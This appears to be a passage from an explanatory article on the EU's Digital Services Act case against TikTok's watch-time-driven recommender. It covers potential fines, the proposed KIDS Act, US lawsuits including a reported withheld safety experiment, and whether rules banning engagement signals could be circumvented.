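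If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) puts the maximum at around €10 billion, based on the turnover of TikTok's parent, ByteDance. ByteDance doesn't publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, 6 percent of which is about $11 billion.

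The case could also end without a fine. In December 2025 the Commission closed the part on advertising transparency by accepting binding commitments from TikTok. The Commission could also act before a final decision, because the DSA allows interim measures where users risk serious harm. It has been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024 but had issued no preliminary finding on them when it announced its findings against TikTok.

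### A rule for children's feeds

Dittmer argues that enforcement under the DSA is slow because regulators have to scrutinize each company's risk reports without clear standards to judge them by. She wants binding design rules that companies must prove they follow.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, goes some way in that direction. In Martin's paraphrase, it would prohibit platforms from "relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children". Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. A week or so before the expected announcement, a senior official had said that new child-safety rules could also speed up DSA enforcement (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don'ts list, EU official says*).

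The act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states must agree on it before it can become law. Members of the Parliament had already asked for more in November 2025, when they called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to the Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

If the final text keeps the word "solely" without setting a minimum weight for other signals, a platform could comply by adding a survey prediction to its ranking formula and giving it almost no weight. The definition of an engagement signal also matters. Engineers usually count likes as engagement, so the rule might prohibit a feed based on likes and watch time but would allow one based on watch time and a survey prediction with almost no weight.

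### Lawsuits in the United States

The Los Angeles trial at which Goodrow testified ended in March 2026. In the first trial of its kind, the jury held both Meta and YouTube responsible for running apps that hook and harm young users, according to Scientific American's *Do you think these social media apps are addictive?*. The verdict was about whole apps, which also have autoplay, notifications and endless feeds, so it doesn't show what ranking by watch time contributed. A company ordered by a court to make its app less addictive might be able to change those features and leave its ranking alone.

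TikTok has settled a case in Alabama. Commission officials told journalists that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case, though they had an obvious interest in making theirs look more ambitious.

The American disclosure most relevant to ranking came from a sealed document about an experiment. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that TikTok had kept a safety change from 10 percent of its American users, about 15 million people, to measure engagement. TikTok designed the change to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, according to Martin. The group without it included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* (Bell, 2026) reports that US senators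 questioned the company about the test in August 2026.

Every A/B test has a control group, and a company needs one to find out whether a safeguard works. This experiment could have provided the evidence that TikTok's risk assessment lacks if the company had compared how people in the two groups were doing, but its reported purpose was to measure the safeguard's effect on engagement. The ethical objection is stronger the more confident TikTok was that the change protected people, and the longer it withheld the change from 15 million of them. Without a comparison of harm across the two groups, we can't tell from one death what the change would have prevented.

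A New York lawsuit makes the related allegation that, during experiments on engagement and advertising revenue, TikTok gave some children and teenagers safety features that did not work, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026). TikTok disputes this. If the allegation is true, those users would have thought they were steering their feeds when they were not.

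### A feed without watch time

The Commission's remedy would help some viewers more than others. The table uses the earlier example of a teenager whose feed starts with 5 percent dieting videos, and assumes that every video lasts 30 seconds. It shows how much of her feed is about dieting after five batches, depending on which signal the platform uses to fill them. It covers two cases, one in which she likes no videos and one in which she likes dieting videos twice as often as other videos.

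| Signal | Never presses like | Likes dieting videos twice as often |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | 63% | 63% |
| Completion | 63% | 63% |
| Likes | **5%** | 63% |

If the platform really does switch to likes, removing watch time protects a girl who lingers on videos that upset her, but not one who presses the like button on them. The Commission's own description of how rabbit holes form includes likes, so a feed built on likes could still lead to one.

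Likes are also ambiguous. As the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out, people may like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, or save it to criticise later, without wanting to see more like it. Asking users directly or letting them choose topics from a list would be clearer, but few people answer questions, as Kuaishou found with its questionnaires. A platform that could no longer use watch time would have to rely on the few users who press buttons to guess what the others want, or show the others whatever is popular.

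People can also game explicit signals. Viewers who press "like" to steer their feeds are at least using the button to say what they want. Creators are a bigger problem because they can ask for likes in every video, and so are organised groups, such as the people who disliked YouTube's review of the year in protest. Both would have more reason to manipulate the signal if likes alone decided recommendations.

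Another difficulty, shown in the middle row of the table, is that completion ranks videos of equal length in exactly the same order as watch time. A ban that covered seconds watched but not completion would leave the teenager's feed as it was. TikTok's leaked formula also had a separate term for the chance that someone plays a video at all, and a company could give more weight to that, or to not swiping away within three seconds. A rule would have to cover all of these to stop TikTok from replacing watch time with a close substitute.

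Even a broad rule might leave watch time with some influence. A model could predict likes from a person's viewing history, so long plays would still shape the feed unless the rule also covered the model's inputs. The company could also keep testing new versions of its recommender and adopt those that increased total viewing. Over many launches, the ranking could then drift towards whatever kept people watching, even if no formula contained watch time.

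Isola suggests judging the safeguards by how often and for how long people get successive videos that are harmful when repeated. A limit on such runs would apply whichever signals a platform used. In the example, a 20 percent limit on dieting videos in each batch would cover both girls. Someone would still have to decide which subjects to limit and how many videos are too many, including for a person who finds videos about depression comforting.
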